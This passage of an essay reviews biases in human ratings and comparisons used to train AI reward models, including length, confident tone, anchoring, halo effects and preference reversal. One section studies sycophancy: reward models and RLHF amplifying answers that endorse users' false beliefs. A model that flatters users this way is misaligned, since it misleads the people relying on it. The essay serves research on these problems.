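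Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the attraction effect appears only under certain conditions, including that people are nearly indifferent between the two original options. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues tried to meet these conditions with a choice between real films, and found an effect of almost exactly zero. However, the distinction between numbers and pictures may be too simple. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* separates visual qualities that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that have no natural order, such as colour.

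How people look over the options may explain some of the variation. In *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) tracked the eye movements of 55 people as they chose from sets of three gambles, drawn as partly filled bars and arranged in a triangle. The decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled, as with the grape drink. This reversal was weaker the more people's eyes moved between the same attribute of different gambles, and stronger when they looked at one gamble at a time.

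These effects are unlikely in a standard comparison of two AI answers because they require a third option, either on the screen or one the rater has just seen. The risk is greater when a rater sees several answers to the same request together or in quick succession. Even then, the attraction effect may be weak because raters read prose rather than a table of scores. Frederick and colleagues reran an earlier experiment that had described quality both in words and with a number, and the attraction effect disappeared once they removed the number.

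### Choices that go in a circle

A model with one latent value per item also implies that preferences are transitive, so a rater who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The classic evidence against this comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed the prizes as numbers and the chances as shaded parts of a wheel.

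Suppose each gamble in a series offers a slightly smaller prize than the one before, with a slightly better chance of winning. A person may choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the difference in chances is hard to see, but switch to the safer bet when comparing the first with the last, because the difference is then obvious. That person prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first. Several of Tversky's participants chose this way when they judged each pair 20 times. Tversky had screened 18 people and kept the eight who had shown signs of circular choices, so the experiment shows that such choices can occur, but not how common they are.

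People may not systematically violate transitivity, although Cousins and colleagues cite Tversky's experiment among decades of evidence for systematic violations of the classical axioms of choice. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data and later experiments, and concluded that most of the data are compatible with preferences that are transitive at any one moment but vary over time.

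Suppose a rater is in one of three moods equally often, and ranks the options A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third. The rater then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. The more frequent choices form a circle, although the rater never holds a circular preference. A group split equally among these three orders would produce the same circle by majority vote. Each transitive order agrees with at most two of the three choices, so if the rater's preferences are always transitive, the three proportions can't add up to more than 2, which is their total here. If each were 80%, they would add up to 2.4, and the rater would have to hold circular preferences at least some of the time.

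Some simple rules produce circular preferences even when the rater's mood doesn't change. Cousins and colleagues describe people who, when deciding which patient should get a kidney, just counted how many facts favoured each one. A rater could judge three answers the same way, by counting the qualities on which each is better. Suppose the answers rank A, B, C from best to worst on accuracy, B, C, A on brevity, and C, A, B on friendliness. Then A beats B on accuracy and friendliness, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and friendliness. This rater will give the same circular labels every time.

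The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences. In both of these examples it would assign the three answers equal values and wrongly predict that the rater is indifferent in every comparison. Circular preferences are a milder problem for pooling than position bias, because a perfectly even circle favours no answer over the others, and uneven circles will cause problems mainly when raters compare some pairs much more often than others.

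### Length, structure and jargon

Randomising the order does not remove a bias toward a feature of the item itself, such as its length. Suppose that, of the same two answers about sleep, the short one is 0.2 better on its merits, but every rater scores the long one 0.5 higher because of its length. The long answer then leads by 0.3 and wins 57% of the labels in either position. Collecting more labels makes the 57% more precise without correcting the bias, and a reward model trained on them will learn to reward length.

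Measuring such an effect requires varying the feature while keeping the rest of the answer fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. To test length, they had a language model expand an answer and change nothing else, then shorten the expanded version, so both versions in the comparison had been rewritten. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models.

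The people chose the longer version in only 33.7% of cases (30 of the 89 pairs that remained after ties and split votes), while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. This is better evidence about padding than about length, since the rewriting was supposed to add words without adding anything useful. A real long answer about sleep may contain advice that the short one lacks, and choosing it for that advice is not a mistake. Raters err when they assume, without checking, that a longer answer is more thorough. A rater who simply enjoys reading more is expressing a preference, even if the extra text adds nothing.

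The raters also often disagreed about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rate implies that all three raters chose the same version in only about 16% of the pairs counted, compared with about 42% for structure. Some of this disagreement may be noise, but people may also differ in how much they want to read.

The source of the reward models' bias towards length is unclear. Earlier studies found that preference correlated with greater length in human-labelled data. But in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train these four models, the correlation between length and the labels was about the same as in the new test, where people leaned towards the shorter version. In this case the bias seems to have arisen or grown during training, so finding it in a reward model does not prove that the raters had it.

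The reward models chose the version with more structure, such as a numbered list, 89.5% of the time, and the people chose it about as often. In the training sample, when one answer was structured and the other wasn't, the label favoured the structured one 65.5% of the time. Headings and lists help people find what they need, so much of this is plausibly a real preference. Choosing the structured answer is an error when the list makes thin content look organised, or when the question needs a connected argument and the rater would see that on reflection.

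In the training sample, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, but in the controlled test, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Reward models chose it 47.5% of the time in the same test. One explanation is that technical terms in ordinary data often come with real expertise, so raters choose answers that contain them without liking the terms themselves. The test used general questions and general raters, and a specialist might well prefer the technical version.

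The vagueness results are weaker evidence about raters because the judges were three members of the research team, who knew what the study was about. They judged answers to questions about research on language processing and mostly preferred the specific ones, whereas the reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time.

### Confident tone

Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested the effect of confidence, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did not, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had language models write in a more or less assertive style and found that the style affected how many factual errors raters thought an answer contained, so the raters were treating tone as evidence about the facts.

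Favoring a wrong answer because it sounds confident is easier to classify as an error than favoring a longer answer. A rater who is trying to judge accuracy and overlooks a mistake because the writer sounds sure has failed at their own task, and would change the label if they learned the truth. Liking a confident tone can still be a legitimate preference when the answer is correct, since needless hedging makes advice about sleep harder to follow. Raters who can't check the facts can't tell confident true answers from confident false ones, so their labels mix the error with the legitimate preference. Adding raters with the same limitation won't separate the two.

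### Agreement, and how training amplifies it

A sycophantic language model endorses what the user believes, even when the belief is wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested people on requests that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and found that they chose the more agreeable of two answers about half the time, which is close to neutral. Three commercial language models used as judges, all from 2025 or earlier, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. But human raters did show a bias in an earlier analysis of labels by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Those raters favoured answers that agreed with the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

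That result could arise because raters find agreement polite or supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second tendency is strongest when the same person writes the request and labels the answers, because rater and user then hold the same misconceptions, but they do not test this. The neutral result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is consistent with their conjecture, since those raters judged answers to other people's opinions. However, the two sets of labels differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

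When a user has a fact wrong, a label that rewards agreement is an error by the standard of an informed rater, though it may accurately record what the rater liked at the time. When the user gives an opinion, on modern art for example, there may be no fact to get wrong. If a rater wants a sympathetic reply to an opinion and would still want one after thinking it over, a label favoring that reply records their preference correctly. Shapira and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by counting only agreement with false beliefs as sycophancy.

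They then show how a lean in the labels can grow. In a standard idealised account of RLHF, training changes the chance of each answer according to

new chance ∝ old chance × exp(k × reward)

where k measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model will score the agreeing answer about 0.2 higher. If the language model agreed with the user in 20% of cases before training, it will agree in 23% of cases when k is 1 and in 65% when k is 10. The raters' lean was only five points from even, but the training applies it again and again to the same behaviour.

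Some developers instead have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If agreeing answers always score slightly higher and the candidates' rewards don't differ for any other reason, the chosen answer will agree whenever at least one candidate does. With the same 20% starting rate, this happens 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with 16. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because the choice depends only on the ranking. In practice, rewards also vary for many other reasons, so the effect is weaker.

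Neither method can amplify something the model never does. If the model is so confident of a fact that it always corrects the user, training has no answers that agree with the user to favour.

When optimization is weak and the reward model can match the labels exactly, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, not just on which kind usually wins. For example, suppose there are ten equally common comparisons. In nine, raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.2 each. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that only 1% choose it, which gives −4.6. The average is about −0.3, so training will reduce agreement even though most raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten. Under stronger optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely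 high rewards can make training increase agreement instead.

Shapira and colleagues checked how often existing reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. Because the model was told to endorse or correct, its answers may differ from those a model would give unprompted, and the experiment did not measure what human raters would have chosen. As predicted, picking the best of more candidates made the language model more sycophantic on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and made it correct the user more often on the others.

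## Biases in graded ratings, and why ratings and comparisons disagree

A rater who sees one answer at a time can't favour the one on the left, but has to decide what each score means. A scale from "bad" to "good" gives little guidance on the difference between a 3 and a 4, so raters draw on other things, such as a number they have just seen, the other items they have scored, or their general impression of the item. When these influences push most raters in the same direction, the second premise fails for ratings too.

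### Anchoring

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number on a later judgement, as when students' social security numbers affected how much they offered for a keyboard. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, looked for it in ratings of chatbot replies. They asked 77 crowdworkers to score 50 sets of replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half of the workers also saw a reference reply with a stated value of 100. The average score was 59 without the reference and 73 with it among workers who scored both qualities on one screen, and 61 and 69 among those who scored them on separate screens.

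The anchored workers also mostly agreed more with one another. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of score variation that comes from differences between items rather than between raters. On the single screen, it rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. A developer who judges labels by rater agreement would therefore choose the anchored ones, although the anchor itself may have produced the agreement.

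Some of the shift may not be error. People who are free to use any number can't know that 100 stands for a good human reply without being told, so the unanchored average of 59 isn't the correct one either. If every rating rises by the same 14 points, the best answer remains the best. But if a developer pools ratings given beside a reference with ratings given without one, the answers in the first batch will look better than they are. Subtracting a constant may not fix this, since on the single screen the reference raised readability scores by 18 points and coherence scores by only 10.

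### The other items in the batch

Ratings also depend on what else the rater has to score. The psychologist Allen Parducci explained this in the 1960s with range-frequency theory, which treats a rating as a compromise between two habits. People stretch the scale so that it runs from the worst item in the set to the best, and they also try to use each part of the scale about equally often. If J is the item's place on the scale, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then

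J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is how far the item lies along the range from the worst item to the best. F is the share of the other items it beats, and w is the weight the rater gives to the range.

Suppose w is a half and a rater reads five answers with qualities of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90. The answer with quality 50 lies halfway along the range and beats three of the other four, so J is 0.625, or 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another rater reads answers with qualities of 10, 50, 70, 80 and 90. The same answer is still halfway along the range but beats only one of the others, so its rating falls to 2.5. The first rater would also give 2.5 to the answer with quality 30. Anyone who pooled these two scores of 2.5 would conclude that the answers with qualities of 30 and 50 are equally good.

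Parducci described this kind of effect in moral judgements in 1968. Students rated how wrong various acts were, such as pocketing a tip that another customer had left for the waitress. They judged the same acts more harshly when the rest of the list consisted of minor misdeeds than when it contained serious ones.

The students may not have changed their minds about the tip. Someone who calls a mouse large and an elephant small still knows which is bigger. Similarly, a rater who gives an answer 4 out of 5 may mean that it is good for its batch. The label is then accurate, but comparing it with labels from another batch is a mistake. A developer who tracks average ratings from month to month risks making this mistake, because an unchanged model will seem to get worse as the other answers in the batch improve.

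The item a rater has just seen can affect the next rating more than the other items do. In a contrast effect, the next rating moves away from that item. Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres reported in 1980 that male students who were watching a television series with three strikingly attractive stars rated a photograph of an ordinary-looking woman lower than other students did. In the opposite effect, assimilation, the next rating moves towards the last one. Lysann Damisch, Thomas Mussweiler and Henning Plessner found assimilation in gymnastics scores from the 2004 Olympics, where athletes received higher scores if they followed a strong performance. In an experiment, they produced assimilation by leading judges to see two athletes as similar, and contrast by leading judges to see them as different.

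Contrast and assimilation add little bias to an average if each rater sees the items in a different random order, because a given answer will follow good answers for some raters and bad ones for others. If every rater sees the same order, they all share the error. One position in the order may also have a fixed advantage. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate two chatbot answers to the same request, one after the other, on a slider from 1 to 100. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher in their fitted model. They found no drift in ratings over the 20 pairs each person judged.

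### The halo effect

A rater who scores several qualities of one item may let a general impression decide every score. Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated the men under them. In three officers' ratings, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar to reflect the men's actual qualities.

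Correlations can't prove this, because fit men might also be better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson, who ran the stockings experiment, avoided this problem in another 1977 study. They showed 118 students one of two recorded interviews with the same lecturer, who had a foreign accent and acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. His looks and accent were the same in both, so the difference in ratings came from his manner.

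A similar pattern appears among the raters who heard recordings in Broukhim and colleagues' study. Among people who heard the same clip, those who thought it sounded better also tended to rate the answer in it higher. That could be a halo effect, or some raters may be generous with every score.

Randomising the order does not remove a halo effect, just as it does not remove a length bias. Suppose a tidy layout makes most raters think an answer is more accurate. Having different people score layout and accuracy won't help if the people who judge accuracy can still see the layout. The developer has to strip the formatting or give the accuracy question to someone who can check the facts.

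### Avoiding parts of the scale

Some raters avoid the ends of a scale, as Santhanam and colleagues mention. Whatever their habits, people may also avoid part of a scale because of the numbers printed on it. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose one of the six lowest points. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% did. A likely reason is that people read 0 as an absence of success and −5 as failure.

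Even careless errors can bias the average at the end of a rating scale, because raters can miss in only one direction. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 5 and a fifth of raters miss by one point. Those raters must all give it a 4, so the average is 4.8 however many raters there are. If an answer that deserves 3 gets as many 4s as 2s, it still averages 3. The gap between the two averages is therefore 1.8 points instead of 2. The first answer still ranks higher, but a developer who uses the averages to measure how much better it is will underestimate the difference.

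### Two bets that people choose and price differently

The errors so far affect ratings within one procedure. A more troubling possibility is that two sensible procedures put the same items in opposite orders. The best-known case is preference reversal, which Slovic later used as evidence that people construct their preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce it. One pair was:

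- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A person who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it than for the other bet. Over six pairs of bets, the answers divided as follows.

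| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When people chose the safe bet, they later asked more for the long shot 83% of the time. When they chose the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. The first kind of reversal was the expected one, and 127 of the 173 students made it every time they chose a safe bet.

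Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could account for this. Suppose each person has one true preference, which is for the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. The rates of slipping cancel out of the calculation, leaving

p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031)

This comes to about 0.29, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value at p = 0.5, so no value of p fits. If p were 0.5, the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common whatever the rate of slips, but the table has 42.5% of one and 3.1% of the other.

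A further experiment used real winnings, long instructions and only 14 participants, each of whom made every choice and named every price three times. Reversals still followed 56% of the final choices of a safe bet. One man chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of his interview, he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He would have passed a test that repeated the same question, because he always chose the safe bet and always priced the long shot higher.

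The experimenters tried to talk 11 of the participants out of their reversals. If persuasion failed, they described how someone could exploit the man in the transcript. That person could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he would rather play, then buy the safe bet back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points. Six people changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this trick. The remaining two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

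Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is a form of anchoring. Someone who names a price for a bet starts from the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the risk. They rarely adjust enough. Safe bets need little adjustment, and their prices averaged 7 cents below what the bets were worth. Long shots need a lot, and their prices averaged $3.56 too high. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the chances, winnings and losses directly. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the winnings had a clear effect on prices but none on choices, while the size of the losses affected choices but not prices.

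### Attempts to remove the reversal

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the result had no bearing on economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible explanations, including poor incentives, confusion and the participants' distrust of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out most of them, but the reversals remained. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, 56% asked a higher price for the long shot when nothing was at stake, and 70% did when playing for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reported reversals among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino.

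Market experience makes reversals less common. Collins and James (2015) cite a 1996 study by James Cox and Grether in which participants priced the bets in repeated auctions. After five rounds, their bids generally agreed with their choices. This favours Plott's later view that people need practice and feedback before their answers reflect their preferences. Raters of AI answers don't bid against one another and lose nothing by giving an inflated score.

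In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out whether the choice or the price was at fault by adding a sure sum of money to the choices. Suppose a person chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. The person then chooses between each bet and $4 in cash. If they take the cash over the long shot, $5 was too high a price. If they take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet, the prices match these choices, but the choices are circular because the person first chose the safe bet over the long shot.

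Only about 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. In roughly two thirds, the person overpriced the long shot, in 6% they underpriced the safe bet, and in 18% they did both. The researchers used the prices only to decide which bet a person would play, so nobody had a reason to set prices as if they were bargaining.

This makes pricing the main cause of the reversals, but only if we take the choices as the standard. Scores from 1 to 5 won't necessarily conflict with comparisons in the same way, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mostly on the chances of winning. The reversal arises because prices and prizes are both in dollars. The nearest equivalent for AI answers might be a form that asks raters how many useful points an answer makes, which would tempt them to start from its length.

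### Judging items alone and side by side

Ratings and comparisons also differ in a way that does apply to ordinary scores. In a 1999 review, Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, from separate evaluation, in which they see each one alone. Two formats can differ in this way even when they use the same scale.

Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

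This happens because some attributes are harder to judge by themselves than others. Hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number barely affects how much people would pay for a dictionary they see alone, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. When people see the two dictionaries side by side, they can compare 10,000 entries with 20,000, and the number of entries becomes as easy to judge as the cover. It then matters more than the cover, because most people who want a dictionary care more about its contents.

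Many qualities of an AI answer, like the number of entries in a dictionary, are hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who reads only the short answer about sleep may not notice that it never mentions seeing a clinician, but the omission is obvious beside the long answer. If two answers give different dates for the same event, a rater who sees both knows that at least one is wrong. Tone, grammar and layout are easier to judge alone, so separate ratings will tend to give them more weight.

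Separate evaluation is sometimes clearly the one in error. Hsee (1998) found that, when rating the sets separately, people judged 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a larger set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as good, since the owner can throw the broken pieces away. The preference reversed when people saw the two sets together.

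Joint evaluation can also mislead people. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options side by side exaggerate differences they would hardly notice later. A shopper may pay extra for a slightly sharper television in a showroom, then take it home and never see the other one again. Chatbot users usually see only one answer too, so if raters choose a longer answer for a detail whose absence no user would have noticed, their comparison is accurate but a poor guide to user satisfaction.

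### Why more raters cannot settle the conflict

Let d be the true difference in value between Hsee's intact and torn dictionaries. Separate evaluation gives the intact one a lead of $4, and joint evaluation gives the torn one a lead of $8. If each procedure adds its own bias, then

d + b(separate) = 4
d + b(joint) = −8

Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between the two biases, $12, but not the size of either. The intact dictionary could really be worth $4 more, with all the bias in joint evaluation, or $8 less, with all of it in separate evaluation. Infinitely many other combinations also fit.

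Collecting more labels will not resolve the disagreement. If the uncertainty around each difference in price is $2 with a few hundred raters, it will be about 20 cents with a hundred times as many. The researcher will then be almost certain that people pay more for the intact dictionary when they see only one dictionary, and more for the torn one when they see both. Pooling will appear to have worked to anyone who ran only one of the two procedures.

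A researcher needs a standard from outside the labels to decide between ratings and comparisons. The dinnerware has one, because a set that contains everything in another set can't be worth less. The dictionaries nearly have one, since a buyer who learned what a good music dictionary contains could judge one with 10,000 entries without seeing a second. That buyer's judgement would establish the true preference in the sense of an informed and reflective one, but not any preference people held before they were asked.

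### Whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable

Developers often prefer comparisons because they believe raters agree on them more, but the evidence is mixed. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) cite a 2018 survey by Albert Gatt and Emiel Krahmer as support for the view that comparisons give more reliable signals and vary less between raters. They also note that Dsouza and Kovatchev recently found ratings and comparisons about equally reliable.

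Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler had reached much the same conclusion in a 2018 study of machine translation. They found that raters agreed with each other, and with their own earlier labels, about equally well whether they used five-point ratings or pairwise comparisons. Ratings became more reliable than comparisons once the researchers standardised each person's scores, which removes differences in how generous people are and how much of the scale they use. Some of the apparent advantage of comparisons may therefore come from analysing ratings without this step.

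Two formats can be equally reliable and still give different results. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover converted ratings of AI answers into preferences and checked them against direct comparisons of the same answers. The two disagreed about 60% of the time. The conflict is smaller than that figure suggests, because a tie in one format and a winner in the other counts as a disagreement, and some labels would change if raters repeated the task. But part of the difference was systematic. Human raters tended to give higher scores to denser answers but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers directly, as we would expect if accuracy is harder to judge when an answer is seen on its own.

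The disagreement also affected evaluation. Models trained on comparisons beat models trained on ratings when the judges made comparisons, but not when they gave ratings. A developer who uses the same format to train and test a model may therefore mistake a bias of the format for an improvement.

The advantage of seeing two answers together depends on raters looking from one to the other. de Langis and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers and recorded what 300 people read as they uncovered it with the mouse. People went back to text they had already read in only 54% of trials, and that figure includes returns to the user's request. In the rest, they read each part once and chose, so they were comparing one answer with their memory of the other. They also tended to skip the later parts of answers. Many comparisons are therefore closer to two quick, separate evaluations than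 the side-by-side layout suggests.

### The same answers read and heard

Whether raters read or hear an answer can change the result as much as the format of the question. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 requests from PRISM, with two chatbot answers to each, and turned the answers into speech. About half of their 94 American raters read the answers and the rest heard them. Each answer got roughly nine ratings in each form.

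A single rater was a poor guide in both groups, with an intraclass correlation of 0.24 for reading and 0.31 for listening. The reliability of an average of k raters follows from the reliability R of one:

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This gives 0.74 for nine readers, compared with 0.81 for listeners, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers call the first nearly good and the second good by the usual thresholds. A hundred readers would reach 0.97.

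But the answer with the higher average among readers also won among listeners for only 53 of the 100 requests, about what chance would give. Some of this disagreement is noise. The reliability figures cover all 200 answers, and a good answer to one request and a bad answer to another are easier to tell apart than two similar answers to the same request. The groups agreed more often when the gap between the two answers was larger. Noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though, because a model that let the effect of listening vary between requests fitted the ratings significantly better than one that didn't. Readers and listeners seem to have wanted somewhat different things from some of the answers, and larger groups would make that difference clearer.

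Both readers and listeners gave longer answers higher ratings, but the effect was about 40% stronger among readers. Listeners can't skim an answer or see its length at a glance. When raters explained their choices, readers wrote more about detail, and listeners wrote more about whether the answer helped the user. Neither group is obviously wrong. A developer of a voice assistant should presumably follow the listeners' ratings, and can't assume that readers' labels are an adequate substitute.

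After rating each pair, the same people also named a winner or declared a tie, so each person's ratings can be compared with their own choices. When readers named a winner, they had scored the two answers 42 points apart on average, and listeners 28 points. When they declared a tie, the scores were only 3 or 4 points apart. The formats agree well here, though raters who have just scored two answers are likely to choose the one they scored higher. A developer who converts ratings into comparisons needs to decide how small a gap in scores counts as a tie, and a cut-off based on readers' scores would discard many pairs on which listeners had a preference.

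### When to use each format

Comparisons suit a developer who wants to know which of two answers is better but does not need to know whether either is good. They avoid most differences in how people use a scale, and the result does not depend on what else was in the rater's batch. They also help when important qualities, such as completeness or factual accuracy, are hard to judge from one answer alone, provided raters read both answers.

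Ratings are better than comparisons when answers must meet a standard. If a developer wants to know whether an answer is safe to give, learning that it is safer than a dangerous one doesn't help. Ratings also require fewer judgements when there are many items, since 20 answers need 20 ratings from each rater but form 190 pairs, although a fraction of those pairs can be enough to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Ratings are also closer to the experience of a user who sees only one answer.

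Broukhim and colleagues recommend ratings for speech because listeners must hear the answers in sequence, and they argue that nobody can correct a bare choice for the advantage of coming second. That is true of a single label, but with many labels in random order, an analyst can add a position term to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate the advantage along with the latent values. The better argument for ratings here is that they record how strongly a listener prefers one answer.

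Developers who can afford it should use both formats on the same sample of answers, with some raters scoring each answer alone and others comparing the answers in pairs. If the two groups prefer different answers in a pair, at least one format is biased. Agreement is weaker evidence that neither is biased, because a confident tone can mislead raters in both formats.

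## Telling a difference in preference from a difference in answering

The third premise of the argument for pooling is that raters read the question alike and want the same thing. Checking this by comparing groups of raters is harder than it looks. Suppose group X gives the long answer about sleep an average of 7.8 out of 10 for helpfulness, and group Y gives it 6.1. The gap could have any of four sources, so it doesn't establish that X likes the answer more.

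Two groups, X and Y, may rate the same responses differently because their preferences differ. People in X may want a detailed plan, for example, while people in Y want a quick tip. The groups may also read the question differently, if "helpful" suggests thoroughness to one and kindness to the other. They may have different response styles, which are habits of using a scale in a certain way whatever the item, such as avoiding high scores. Finally, the samples may contain different sorts of people. If X's raters are students and Y's are retired, the difference in ratings may be due more to age than to culture.

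Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalising a model may be appropriate when people want different things, but that developers should fix the question when people read it differently. Outsiders can seldom tell which is the case. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compared RLHF with survey research, using OpenAI's public documents since 2017, and concluded that RLHF falls short of survey standards on whether questions measure what they should and on which population the raters represent.

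### Response styles

Suppose two groups feel the same about two answers, and accurate ratings of those feelings would be 5.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. One group exaggerates every distance from the midpoint by a third, so its members give 6 and 2. The other shrinks every distance by a third, so its members give 5 and 3. The first group would seem more enthusiastic to a developer who collected ratings only of good answers, and harsher to one who collected ratings only of bad answers.

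In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) looked for such habits among more than 5,000 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The students answered 57 questions about school and daily life on seven-point scales. The table gives the average number of times a student chose the midpoint or one of the two ends.

| Students | Midpoint (4) | Ends (1 or 7) |
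|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Taiwan | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Canada | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| United States | 11.7 | 15.0 |

The East Asian students chose the midpoint more often, but only the Americans chose the ends of the scale more often than the other groups. These differences are small compared with those between individuals. Within each country, the number of questions a student answered with an end of the scale had a standard deviation of between 7 and 10.

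Within Japan, Taiwan and the United States, students who endorsed individualism more strongly also chose the ends of the rating scale more often, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.24. Chen and colleagues took this as support for a link between culture and response style. But they measured individualism on the same kind of seven-point scale, and the average student scored on the individualist side of the midpoint. A habit of choosing the ends would therefore tend to make a student look more individualist, which could produce some of the correlation.

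To see whether response styles had distorted the comparisons between countries, the researchers merged the three points on each side of the midpoint, turning the seven-point scales into three-point ones. They then dropped the midpoint answers, leaving two points. Japanese and American students differed significantly on 47 questions with the original scale, 46 with three points and 47 with two. For Canada and the United States, where the original differences were smaller, the number of questions with significant differences fell from 27 to 16 with either shorter scale.

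This is good evidence that the use of midpoints and ends did not create most of the differences between East Asian and North American students. But merging points also discards real differences between mild and strong agreement, which may explain part of the fall from 27 to 16. It also doesn't correct a habit that moves people across the midpoint, such as modesty that leads someone to rate their ability 3 when they believe it is 5.

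Response styles also differ within countries and within regions. Chen and colleagues cite Jerald Bachman and Patrick O'Malley, who found in 1984 that African-American adolescents chose "agree" or "disagree" over "mostly agree" or "mostly disagree" more often than white adolescents did. Bachman and O'Malley suspected that this might explain reported differences in self-esteem. Research Live's *Lost in translation?*, a trade article about market research in several countries, reports significant differences between China and Japan, so a single correction for "Asian" raters would be a mistake.

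One simple remedy is to remove the midpoint. *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias* (1998) compared managers from China, Japan and Hong Kong with managers from the United States, Germany and Britain, and found that an even number of options reduced the tendency to answer near the middle. But this forces neutral raters to pick a side. Another is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This would make the two groups in the example above agree, but it would also erase a real difference if one group liked all the answers more.

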